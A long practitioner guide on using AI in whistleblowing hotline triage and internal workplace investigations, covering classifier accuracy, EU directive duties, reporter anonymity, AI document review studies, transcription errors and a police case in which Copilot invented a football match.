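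Suppose the Polish warehouse clerk had written only that deliveries "don't match the paperwork" and that the site manager knows about it. A classifier could label this a minor stock-keeping problem. Under those rules, the report would go to her site, perhaps to the manager she is accusing. Name matching might not prevent this, because she gave only his job title.

A serious report marked minor gets a later deadline and a less experienced handler, who is less likely to look closely because of the label. If the handler or the system then closes it, the file shows a minor matter that was resolved. Developers often use closed cases to train and test the next version of the classifier, so the error can spread. The clerk's report becomes an example of a minor complaint, and the classifier's wrong label appears correct when tested against it.

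In *How Compliance Teams Can Use AI to Support Investigations Without Losing Trust*, Byrne warns of the same risk, writing that AI should not "quietly downgrade serious allegations". She is an executive at Ethisphere, a company that sells compliance services.

### What it costs to read 1,000 reports

If 50 of 1,000 reports are serious, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 140 reports, 45 serious and 95 harmless, and misses 5 serious ones among the remaining 860. A lower threshold might raise sensitivity to 98% and reduce specificity to 60%. The classifier would then flag 429 reports, 49 of them serious, and miss 1 serious report among the remaining 571.

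| What people read | Reports read | Hours, at 15 minutes each | Serious reports nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reports, at 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 140 | 35 | 5 |
| Flagged reports, at 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity | 429 | 107 | 1 |
| Every report | 1,000 | 250 | 0 |

Fifteen minutes is a reasonable assumption for a first reading. Reading everything takes 215 more hours than the first option and brings 5 additional serious reports to a person's attention, or 43 hours each. At €60 an hour, that is about €2,600 per report. Compared with the second option, reading everything brings one additional serious report to a person's attention, at a cost of about €8,600. That is a lot for one report, but little compared with the cost of a bribery case or a fatal accident that the company could have prevented.

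In a company of 60,000 people, reading all 1,000 reports means four each working day, which takes about an hour.

### How accurately language models sort similar reports

Nobody appears to have published an independent study of AI triage on workplace hotline reports. The closest evidence comes from free-text safety incident reports and patient complaints in hospitals, and from software projects that sort bug reports.

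Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, used 101,239 incident reports from a Canadian health system. A review committee had rated 1,037 of them, about 1%, as severe. The researchers trained a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 to rank reports by severity and tested it on a fifth of the data. The model's top 200 reports contained 77% of the severe cases, compared with 21% when the reports were sorted by the ratings staff had given when filing them. The paper's more prominent figure for the model, 83%, comes from an easier test in which nearly 39% of the reports were severe.

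This is good evidence for using AI to order a queue, but not for leaving the rest unread, because a team that read only the top 200 of roughly 20,000 reports would have missed nearly 50 severe ones. The true number could be higher, because the committee examined only the 2,675 reports that specialists had picked out, and the researchers assumed that all the others were not severe. If a specialist had overlooked a severe report and the model had ranked it low, that ranking would have been counted as correct.

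Models are usually better at recognising the subject of a complaint than its severity. Koh, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, tested three models, now fairly old, on 1,816 complaints from clinics in Singapore. The models agreed with trained human coders on the broad subject 78% to 81% of the time. For high severity, their F1 scores were only 0.24 to 0.29, even though the researchers had first told them the correct category. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged items that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

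The best of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly classified 78.9% of complaints as high severity or not. A model that never labelled a complaint high severity would have scored slightly higher, at 79.2%. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the model's sensitivity, the share of serious reports it correctly flags.

Newer models do well on simple questions. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with pharmacists on 96% of 200 Swedish incident reports about whether the incident involved medication. Its accuracy fell to 76.5% when it classified the type of medication error.

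The newest models in these studies also struggle when a case is ambiguous. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 5,074 synthetic cases built around Minnesota's rules on which incidents hospitals must report to the state. The models could ask for missing facts before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict in 95.3% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 94.6%. In 257 cases, the rules were silent or contradictory, and the right answer was to call the case uncertain so that a person could decide. On those cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 66.5%, and the older GPT-5 scored 7.8%. When they got these cases wrong, they mostly called the incident reportable, which is the safer mistake because a person then looks at it.

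Hotline reports are often incomplete as well as ambiguous. When Han and colleagues removed a decisive fact from a case, GPT-5.5 asked no question 16% of the time. Real reports are also messier than synthetic ones, and a frightened employee may leave out details on purpose. Accuracy on hotline reports could therefore be lower than in these hospital studies.

Some organisations will prefer a small model that runs on their own computers, which keeps reports in-house but may be less accurate. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) tested such models on sorting 2,000 bug reports into four severity levels. A team that read only the reports rated critical would have missed 64% of the critical bugs with one model and 31% with another. The second model also recognised only 21% of the minor bugs.

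### Reports in other languages

An AI model can rate the urgency of the same facts differently depending on the language. For *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) wrote 100 emergency scenarios with the help of a chatbot, machine-translated them into 29 languages, and asked Llama 3.2 to rate their urgency. The model rated a major gas leak in a residential area "critical" in English and Indonesian, "medium" in Chinese, "low" in Marathi and "not urgent" in Amharic. It gave usable ratings for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages.

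Llama 3.2 is a small model that officially supports eight languages, so a current commercial system should do better. Some of the errors also came from the translations. The paper claims that human raters stayed consistent across languages, but its text and tables differ on which results came from the humans, so the comparison with humans is weak. These results are a reason to ask for accuracy figures in each language that employees use, because a good average can hide a failure in one of them.

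Spelling and script can also affect how a model triages a report. *Script Gap (2025)* compared how models triaged real messages from patients in Indian languages, and found that results differed between messages in the native script and those in Latin letters. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones, and employees may do the same when they report misconduct.

Translating reports into English before classification passes any translation errors on to the classifier. If "he said I would regret it" becomes "he said he regretted it", neither the classifier nor someone reading only the English can detect the threat. Someone who knows the original language should therefore read the original text of a translated report before anyone closes it.

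### What the EU Whistleblowing Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), better known as the Whistleblowing Directive, requires companies with at least 50 workers and most public bodies to run an internal reporting channel. The directive covers breaches of EU law in areas such as procurement, financial services, product safety and data protection. Member states implement it through their own laws and can extend it to other kinds of misconduct.

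The organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days. It must designate an impartial person or department to follow up diligently, stay in contact with the reporter and ask for more information where necessary. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. If it never sends an acknowledgement, the three months begin when the seven days run out.

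Software can send the acknowledgement, but it is doubtful whether it can close a report. The directive contains no rule on AI and doesn't expressly require a person to read each report. However, under the directive, closing a procedure is part of follow-up, which is the job of the impartial person or department. A department that let a classifier close reports nobody had opened would have difficulty showing that its follow-up was diligent.

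The rules for public authorities support this reading. Member states may let an authority close a report that is clearly minor, but only after the authority has duly assessed it. They may also let it close a report that repeats an earlier one without meaningful new information. In both cases, the authority must give its reasons to the person who made the report. The directive contains no such exceptions for a company's internal channel. A court could still be more lenient toward a well-tested system.

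Member states decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. Where national law requires follow-up on anonymous reports, that follow-up must be as diligent as it is for named ones, so a company can't triage a report less carefully because it is anonymous.

Automatic transcription of phone reports raises a smaller problem. If the reporter consents, the organisation may keep either a recording of the call or a complete and accurate transcript prepared by the responsible staff. An AI transcript that no staff member has compared with the call hardly fits that description. The reporter must also have the chance to correct and sign the transcript.

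### What an AI supplier may see

Article 16 of the directive forbids disclosing the reporter's identity to anyone beyond the authorised staff who receive or follow up on reports, unless the reporter explicitly consents. The ban also covers any information from which someone could deduce the identity, even indirectly. It has a narrow exception for official investigations and court proceedings. An outside company may run the channel, but it must meet the same confidentiality requirements. Member states must penalise breaches of confidentiality.

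The company that runs the hotline may send the text of each report to a language model hosted by another company, which may store the text to investigate faults or abuse. An engineer there who opens a stored report is unlikely to count as authorised staff. The organisation therefore needs to know which companies receive the text, how long they keep it and whether any of their employees can read it. The contract should forbid these companies to train models on the reports, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

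### How a report can identify its author

Removing the name from a report doesn't make it anonymous, because clues such as writing style can still reveal who wrote it. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, gives whistleblowing as an example of this danger and points out that people leave samples of their writing on their employers' computers.

*Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations (2026)* includes a test of whether a simple classifier based on word frequencies could identify which of seven people wrote a work email from Enron. The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.825, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. Two tools designed to disguise a writer's style reduced the score by only 1.2% and 11.5%. A manager trying to work out which of his staff reported him may have a similarly small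 number of suspects.

The facts in a report can also identify its author, and language models have made this kind of identification much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a second test, it identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers could not fully verify those matches.

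The forum users were easy to identify because they had not been hiding and had written far more than a typical hotline report contains. But an employer can search its staff list, shift rotas and door records instead of the whole internet, and Lermen and colleagues note that a smaller pool of candidates makes identification easier. They did not test hotline reports, so the size of the risk there is unknown.

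One sentence might be enough to identify the clerk, because perhaps only three people knew that her colleague had asked about the invoices before he lost his shifts. An AI paraphrase could disguise her style but would keep that fact. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found that common methods of removing personal data leave subtler clues like this in the text. A member of the case team should therefore read each summary before it leaves the team and ask who could have known each fact.

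An AI-generated follow-up question such as "Which shift do you work?" may help an investigator, but it also narrows the list of possible reporters. Nobody can review each question while the reporter is typing, so compliance staff should decide in advance what the software may ask.

### Complaints drafted with AI

A practitioners' article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, describes AI-drafted complaints that run to dozens of pages, with numbered allegations and several legal theories, where a complaint would once have been a few paragraphs. The article warns that this polish can make a complaint look stronger than it is, because AI tools may fill gaps and present uncertain points as settled. The article is based on practical experience rather than measurement. Employees have good reasons to use these tools, especially when writing in a second language, so the person reading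 a report shouldn't hold AI drafting against them.

A classifier trained on older reports could also be misled. It may associate legal vocabulary with serious cases, because few people used to write that way about minor ones. A polished complaint about parking spaces could then rank above two clumsy lines about a forged safety certificate. Byrne worries about people who write vague or emotional reports, which a system may treat as less credible.

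Some systems process only the beginning of a long complaint. Koh and colleagues gave their models the first 3,000 characters of each complaint, which shortened fewer than 3% of them. But a twenty-page complaint has perhaps 50,000 characters. If the reporter first mentions retaliation on page nine, a system with that limit will classify the report without that information. Current models can process much longer texts, but buyers should ask whether the product still has a limit.

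The person doing triage can reduce the influence of a report's writing style by first listing the concrete facts, such as who did what, when, and how the reporter knows. They should base the severity rating on that list. If a twenty-page report yields almost no facts, the next step is to ask the reporter for details, since the complaint may still be true.

### False trends in hotline data

Hotline reports also reach the board as charts and percentages. Tools that answer questions in plain language, like the one NAVEX describes, make these charts quick to produce, but they also make it easy to present a trend that doesn't exist.

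Small numbers are the most common cause. Suppose a site had four reports last year and eight this year, which a chart would show as a 100% increase. If nothing has changed and reports arrive at random, a site with twelve reports over two years has about a 19% chance of receiving eight or more of them in the second year. A company with twenty such sites should expect about four of them to show a rise at least this large by chance. The board should see the number of reports beside any percentage, and several years of data where they exist.

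A change in how reports are categorized can have the same effect. Suppose a company records 60 harassment reports and 10 retaliation reports a year. A new classifier then assigns to retaliation 20 reports that would previously have been recorded as harassment. Retaliation appears to triple, although employees have reported the same things. To check whether the classifier explains an increase, the analyst can run last year's reports through it and compare the results. If that isn't possible, the chart should show a break at the date of the change.

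Even a stable classifier distorts trends. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it flags 140 of 1,000 reports when 50 are serious. If the number of serious reports doubles to 100, it flags 180, an increase of only 29%. Changing the threshold to the more sensitive setting would raise the original 140 to 429 with no change in conduct. Figures on serious misconduct should therefore use the ratings of people who read the reports, not the AI's flags.

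Duplicates inflate the numbers too. If nine colleagues report the same manager, a chart may show nine harassment cases instead of one. Copies can also come from careless data handling. The public file of bug reports that Kanatov and colleagues used had 421,006 rows, but 60,000 were exact copies of the earliest reports, because the standard loading software joined two overlapping files. A chart of reports by year would have shown a false peak at the start.

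However, merging duplicates automatically is risky. Kanatov et al. cite earlier research in which about half of duplicate bug reports had different severity ratings, so two reports of one event may not look alike in the data. The nine colleagues may also be separate witnesses, and one of them may mention something new. Analysts should count reports and incidents separately, and a person should compare the texts before anyone closes a report as a duplicate.

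Before a figure goes to the board, the analyst should check the query that produced it. The software may have counted reports by closing date instead of arrival date, or left out open cases. A rise may also have an innocent explanation, such as a training campaign that encouraged people to speak up. When a claim depends on only a dozen reports, the analyst should read them. The board paper also needs a privacy check, because a phrase like "one retaliation report from the Polish warehouse" could identify the clerk who made it.

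### Reading every report or only the flagged ones

People misjudge reports too, which is a fair argument against relying on them to read everything. In the Canadian study, hospital staff's severity ratings were far worse than the model's ranking. There are also too many reports for a specialist team to read promptly. England's national system received more than 4.4 million patient safety reports between 2020 and 2022, according to Chen and colleagues. A good ranking would bring the worst cases to a person sooner.

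Few hotlines have that problem. A full-time reader who spends fifteen minutes on each report can read about 6,600 a year, which is every report from a company of 400,000 people at the median reporting rate. If long AI-drafted complaints doubled the reading time, one reader could still cover a company of 200,000.

AI ratings are still useful when a person reads every report, because a serious case is then missed only if both the reader and the rating are wrong. That protection is weaker if the reader just accepts the rating, so the reader should make a first judgment before seeing it.

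An organisation would need more than seven full-time staff to read every message in a general complaints inbox that receives 50,000 a year. It should separate the hotline from the inbox and have people read every hotline report. For the inbox, it can set the classifier to a high sensitivity and have people read the flagged messages and regularly check a sample of the rest.

Software can rank hotline reports as they arrive and immediately alert someone on call to an apparent threat to life. A person should read all other reports within about two working days, and always before the seven-day deadline for acknowledgement. A longer wait gives people time to delete evidence or retaliate. Until someone has read a report, only the central team should have access to it, because nobody can undo a disclosure to an accused manager.

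| AI output | What a person should do |
|---|---|
| Reading order | Nothing beforehand, provided that someone reads every report in time |
| Category | Correct it while reading the report |
| Low severity rating | Read the original before the rating delays or limits follow-up |
| Route to a team outside the central one | Check for conflicts of interest before giving access |
| Suggested closure, including as a duplicate | Read the report, in its original language if possible, and decide |
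| Standard acknowledgement | Approve the wording once |
| Follow-up questions at intake | Approve the permitted topics in advance and check samples of the conversations |
| Other messages to the reporter | Approve each one before it goes out |
| Summary for people outside the case team | Remove identifying details before release |
| Trend for the board | Check the query, the counts and the underlying reports before presenting it |

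## Which parts of an investigation must stay with the investigator?

The investigator should decide whom to believe and whether the allegation is true. She has to hear the accused person's answer before she decides, and she must be able to explain her decision. Once a case is open, AI can do much of the searching, transcribing and sorting, as long as she checks whatever she relies on against the original documents and recordings.

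### Scope and plan

Suppose the company opens a case on the Polish warehouse, where the clerk reported that the site manager approves invoices for deliveries that never arrived. The investigation plan lists the allegations, the period to examine, the people whose emails the team will collect and the order of the interviews. A language model can draft this plan in a minute. It may also suggest records the investigator hadn't thought of, such as gate logs or the supplier's company registration.

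The draft plan tends to repeat any mistake made in triage, so if triage dropped the colleague's lost shifts, the plan won't cover them either. It may also propose collecting far more than the allegation justifies, such as five years of the manager's emails, including those to his doctor. A plan designed only to prove the allegation leaves out innocent explanations, such as the possibility that the goods went to another site.

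The investigator should therefore list the allegations from the original report before she reads the AI's draft. She should also decide herself whose data to collect and whom to interview first, because a search intrudes on people's privacy and an early interview can warn the manager.

### How a language model searches documents

Most experience with AI document search comes from lawsuits, in which each side has to hand over its relevant documents. For over a decade, lawyers have used software that learns from a sample they label and then ranks the rest. A language model works from written instructions instead. *Beyond the Bar* tested this approach with GPT-4 in a live legal matter, using the kind of review protocol lawyers already write for human reviewers.

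*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a current product, Relativity aiR, reviews documents. Lawyers write a prompt that explains the case and defines what counts as relevant. For each document, the model produces a relevance score, an explanation, and a counter-argument that lists assumptions or missing facts that could reverse the result. The user then chooses which scores are high enough to count as relevant.

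A system that reads one document at a time can miss a document that matters only alongside others. An email from the warehouse manager that reads "same as last month, I'll sort out the gate" doesn't mention invoices, but it becomes important once the investigator knows that the gate log has no entry for the lorry.

AI can also help with ordinary searches. *A Cloud-Native Architecture for Human-in-Control LLM-Assisted OpenSearch in Investigative Settings* (2026) presents an experimental system that turns an investigator's question into a formal search query. The query may run without errors but leave out a common misspelling of the supplier's name. The investigator could then mistake an empty result for a lack of evidence. She should read the query and check that it finds a document she already knows is there.

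False alarms are common too, especially if the user asks the model to find anything suspicious. In an example from *Scout* (2025), a language model analysed a routine Enron email about the company's bonus process and listed the email's "somewhat authoritative and urgent" tone under "potential concerns".

### How AI compares with human reviewers

The main measures are recall (also called sensitivity) and precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared aiR with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's earlier legal matter. The tool achieved 89% recall and 85% precision. It was less reliable at identifying which issue a document concerned, a task closer to what an investigator needs.

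*Results Are In*, by Keeling, summarises a larger test by the law firm Redgrave and appears on the website of Relativity, the company that sells aiR. The test used about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules.

One group used aiR, which took about 18 hours of lawyers' time. In the other group, 24 people reviewed the documents in an order chosen by older software, and the review took about 1,123 hours. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's results and found 73 relevant. The AI had found 64 of them (88%) and the human team 47 (64%). However, 29% of the documents the AI selected were relevant, compared with 39% of those the team selected.

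In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that the headline comparison was unfair because the AI's selections had counted as final, while the human team could reject what the older software had selected. They recalculated recall with both systems under the same conditions.

| Recall, measured against the expert | Software's selection is final | Reviewers can reject documents |
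|---|---|---|
| Language model (aiR) | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older software | 97.2% | 64% |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software had given the reviewers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in the argument, since they developed the older methods they recommend. But their analysis matters for anyone who adds human review to an AI search, because the language model's recall fell from 88% to 59.5% when the team's judgments were final.

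The human team seems to have missed relevant documents mostly by opening and rejecting them. The older software had shown them about 71 of the 73 documents that were relevant by the expert's standard, and they kept only 47. These reviewers didn't have the AI's explanations, which might have changed some of their decisions. Even so, a second reader who understands the case less well than the investigator can make the search worse.

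The expert was fallible too. Redgrave later showed him the AI's reasoning on 151 documents that the expert had marked irrelevant and the AI had marked relevant, and he changed his mind on ten. Keeling presents this as the AI catching what a person had missed. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, objects that no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. Cameron is right that the experiment can't settle this, although the expert stood by his decision on most of the 151. Nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning could also lead him to reject documents that he had marked relevant.

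In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in California in June 2026, LinkedIn used aiR to make the final decisions on relevance, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs didn't object to that, and the court refused their request for the error figures. Berman and colleagues take the case as a sign that courts are increasingly willing to accept AI as the reviewer. The case is a weaker guide to internal investigations, because the other side in a lawsuit can argue about the search, whereas an accused employee seldom learns what the company searched for.

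Recall also counts every document equally, so a search that finds 88% of the relevant documents may still miss the signed delivery note that clears the manager. The investigator should run separate searches for evidence in his favour and read a random sample of what the AI rejected. She should also open every document she intends to rely on, along with the messages before and after it.

### Interviews

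AI can suggest interview questions, transcribe the recording, translate it and write a summary. The questions are usually harmless, since the investigator can ignore bad ones. In the transcript, a missing "not" can reverse an answer, and the software may attribute one speaker's words to another.

British social work offers recent evidence on AI notes of sensitive conversations. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, published a study of 39 social workers in 17 local authorities. Many welcomed the time AI saved, but the institute warned of invented content and bias. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's description of current evaluation as "limited and light-touch". CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that 85 local authorities use such tools and that some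 official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts.

A study of this kind can show that serious errors reach official files, but not how often. In medicine, the evidence on whether similar tools improve the accuracy of clinical notes is mixed, according to Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*.

In the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the social workers took full responsibility for the AI's notes but differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what a "human in the loop" meant. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that social workers may also face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in the notes. An employer that gives investigators these tools should therefore set a rule for checking the notes and allow time for it.

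At a minimum, the investigator should listen again to every passage she plans to quote or rely on. She should also give the witness the transcript to correct while the conversation is fresh. If the interview was in Polish, someone who speaks the language should check the important answers against the recording.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

Suppose a forklift driver at the warehouse tells the investigator, "I didn't see a lorry on 14 March. But I was on the early shift, and that supplier comes in the afternoon." The AI's summary reads, "The driver worked on 14 March and did not see a delivery." Both parts of the summary are true, but together they look like evidence that the delivery never happened, although the driver had gone home before it was due.

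If a summary leaves out a witness's qualification, the reader concludes that the witness gave none. The risk is greater when someone prompts the model for "evidence of fraud", because the driver's explanation about his shift isn't evidence of fraud and the model may leave it out. Summaries also tend to keep points that come up repeatedly and omit details a witness mentions only once.

Reviewers usually check a summary sentence by sentence, opening the citation for each. This can find false statements but not omissions, because a missing sentence has no citation to open. A citation also shows only that the system looked at the right document, not that it understood the document correctly, a point Cameron credits to Maura Grossman.

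To find what a summary omits, the investigator has to read the original statement first, note the points that help or hurt each side, and then look for them in the summary. When a file is too long to read in full, she should do this for the main witnesses and the accused, and use the other summaries only to decide which originals to open.

### Timelines

A timeline puts events from many documents in order. AI can extract hundreds of dates from emails, invoices and shift plans much faster than a person, but it can also confuse 3 April with 4 March or treat an invoice date as the delivery date. Events that left no document, such as a conversation in the yard, won't appear unless a witness mentions them.

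The order of events can also suggest a cause that isn't there. In the warehouse case, the colleague asked about the invoices on a Monday and lost his shifts the following week. That looks like retaliation on a timeline, but it probably wasn't if the manager had finished the new shift plan the Friday before. The investigator needs to check when the manager created and last changed the plan, not just which week it covers.

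Good results in document search may not carry over to timelines and summaries. As Cameron points out, the Redgrave study tested only yes-or-no decisions about relevance. A timeline is harder to score because two investigators could reasonably include different events. For each entry that matters to the outcome, the investigator should open the source and confirm the date, the people involved and what the date refers to.

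### The football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police assessed the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October, a local safety group that advises the city council recommended that Maccabi's fans receive no tickets. The decision caused a national row, and the police wrote a longer report for another meeting on 24 October. It stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had never played each other.

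Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, traced the claim to a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Cooke was then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. His letter lists seven other inaccuracies in the report, several of which exaggerated the behaviour of Maccabi's fans at an earlier match in Amsterdam. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, whose officers expected trouble from these fans and presented the evidence accordingly.

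The West Ham error can't have caused the original recommendation, because it first appeared in the report a week later. But the British parliament's Home Affairs Committee found in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that other false claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot. A police letter of 10 October, six days before the group made its decision, already included some information from an AI search. The committee also saw evidence that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot.

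A simple check of that day's results would have exposed the invented match, because West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos. A call to London's Metropolitan Police would also have exposed the mistake immediately. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the committee he would have expected the force to ask the Met how the Maccabi fans had behaved at the match, The Jewish Chronicle reported.

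The force's procedure required its intelligence unit to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the report had bypassed the unit and that the officer in charge of intelligence had taken no part in preparing it. The most senior level of the force apparently approved the report, but approval without corroboration failed, as it often does when the approver shares the author's expectations.

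Not every problem came from AI. The report also put the number of Dutch police officers in Amsterdam at 5,000, which the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". An officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of a call with the Dutch police, so nobody could establish exactly what they had told him.

The chief constable told the committee twice that the force had not used AI to find the match. In December he blamed social media research, and in January he blamed a Google search. He later corrected himself in writing. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out. If the researcher had marked the claim as AI output when it entered the file, the report's author and the chief constable would have known to check it.

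In August 2026, the IOPC (2026), which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

### Whom to believe

In the warehouse case, the clerk says the manager knew the lorries never came, while the manager says he signed the invoices in good faith. AI can list every point where either account conflicts with the records or with what the same person said earlier. It can't reliably tell a lie from a memory lapse, a translation error or an omission by a frightened witness. It may also favour the person who writes more fluently.

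Psychologists have repeatedly found that most people do little better than chance at spotting liars from their behaviour either. The case for human judgment rests instead on the investigator's ability to put a contradiction to a witness, ask how the witness knows what she claims, and check the answer with somebody else. The AI's list of contradictions is therefore useful as a list of questions for the next interview.

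Some vendors offer software that infers emotions from a person's face or voice. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer emotions in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. An employer therefore cannot legally use a tool that rates how nervous an employee sounds in an interview. Software that labels the wording of an email as angry falls outside the ban, though it may still count as high-risk under the Act if the employer uses it to evaluate staff. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

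California now has a similar law. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) contains the final text, which the governor signed on the same day as SB 947. It bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state. The definition of a surveillance tool includes almost any system that collects employees' communications or behaviour without a person observing them directly. It isn't limited to biometric data, so it probably covers software that scores the mood of employees' emails.

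The law doesn't specify a start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most Californian laws signed this year. The penalty is up to $500 per violation. An awkwardly worded clause allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety". It is unclear whether this would let an employer infer emotions for safety reasons, but an investigation into false invoices is very unlikely to qualify.

Neither ban mentions lying, but software that detects supposed lies from signs of stress has to infer an emotional state first, even if a vendor argues that deception isn't an emotion. Ordinary meeting software may also raise the problem, because some transcription tools may score speakers' mood. Compliance teams should check for this feature and switch it off before an interview.

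### Findings

A finding states whether the evidence supports an allegation. AI can check a draft finding for unsupported claims and omitted evidence, but it shouldn't decide the outcome.

The investigator has to give the accused person a chance to answer. A model can only work with what is in the file, and the best evidence for the defence often isn't there until somebody asks. The manager might say that head office told him by phone to send the goods to another site. The investigator then has to call head office and look at the other site's records. If the AI has already written "substantiated", she is likely to treat his answer as an excuse.

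The standard of proof in most internal investigations is whether it is more likely than not that the misconduct happened. A model's report of "substantiated, 85% confidence" doesn't show that this standard has been met, because a language model can produce such a number without calculating anything. Even a carefully tested score only shows how often similar files ended in a particular way. It doesn't measure how strong the evidence is against the manager under investigation, and it can't take account of an answer he hasn't yet given.

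Finally, a person has to give reasons for the decision. An employee who challenges a dismissal can ask the decision-maker why they believed one witness over another. A British tribunal will ask whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. A manager who adopted the AI's conclusion without studying the evidence will have trouble showing any of this. California's SB 947 also requires employers to corroborate the AI's output when they rely primarily on it.

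The investigator should write down her finding and main reasons before she asks AI to draft the report. Otherwise the model supplies the reasons and she only looks for grounds to disagree. She should then compare each finding in the draft with the evidence and check that "probably knew" hasn't become "knew".

### Recommended sanction

If the investigation confirms the misconduct, AI can search past cases for how the company punished similar misconduct. This can reveal unfair differences, for example if warehouse staff lost their jobs for something that got managers a warning. But a model that recommends a sanction based on them will repeat those differences. It may also treat cases as similar because they have the same label, although "expense fraud" can mean a €40 taxi fare or €40,000 in false invoices.

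Whoever recommends the sanction should open the files of the cases used for comparison, check what the employees actually did, and look for circumstances that the case system doesn't record, such as pressure from a superior. In Britain, the Acas code advises employers to use different people for the investigation and the disciplinary hearing where practicable. The person who decides at the hearing should read the evidence before seeing any penalty the AI suggested, or the separation loses much of its value.

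### Human investigators are inconsistent too

The strongest objection to leaving these jobs to people is that people do them badly. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement between reviewers by dividing the number of documents that both called relevant by the number that at least one called relevant, so full agreement would give 1. The Redgrave expert and the review team scored 0.32, and pairs of professional reviewers in earlier studies scored between 0.16 and 0.35. One expert who judged the same documents at different times scored between 0.60 and 0.81 against himself.

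Software can also outperform people on some legal tasks. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people who check lawyers' invoices against billing rules. On individual invoice lines, the best models reached an F-score of 81%, while the best human group reached 43%. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software to legal departments, but the gap is large enough that it is hard to dismiss the result for that reason.

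AI could make investigators' work fairer. It can apply the same instructions to every document, however long the review takes. It can search for evidence against the investigator's preferred theory, which might have helped West Midlands Police. It can also compare outcomes across hundreds of closed cases and show whether investigators believe some groups of employees less often than others.

But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gives too little weight to witnesses who write poor English will do so in every case, whereas different investigators make different mistakes. Reviewers can also check an invoice against billing rules, but when two people give different accounts of a private conversation, the right answer may never be known, so nobody can show that the software judges credibility better than people do.

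AI is best used here to challenge a view the investigator has already formed. She writes down a provisional conclusion, asks the model for the best case against it, and returns to the evidence wherever there is a good point in the response. She should do this whichever way she is leaning. The Redgrave expert reconsidered only the documents the AI would have added, and a one-way check like that can introduce its own bias.

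### Agents that carry out several steps

An AI agent could receive the clerk's report, plan the investigation, search the emails, build the timeline and draft a finding before anyone looks at the case. Researchers are already testing such systems on financial crime. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews several of them, including one that investigates credit-card fraud in an average of seven steps. That system's developers tested it on 500 investigations and mainly measured whether it recovered the evidence, reasoned consistently and used a reasonable amount of computing. The review argues that evaluations should also cover completeness, faithfulness to the evidence, usefulness to analysts and the risk of automation bias.

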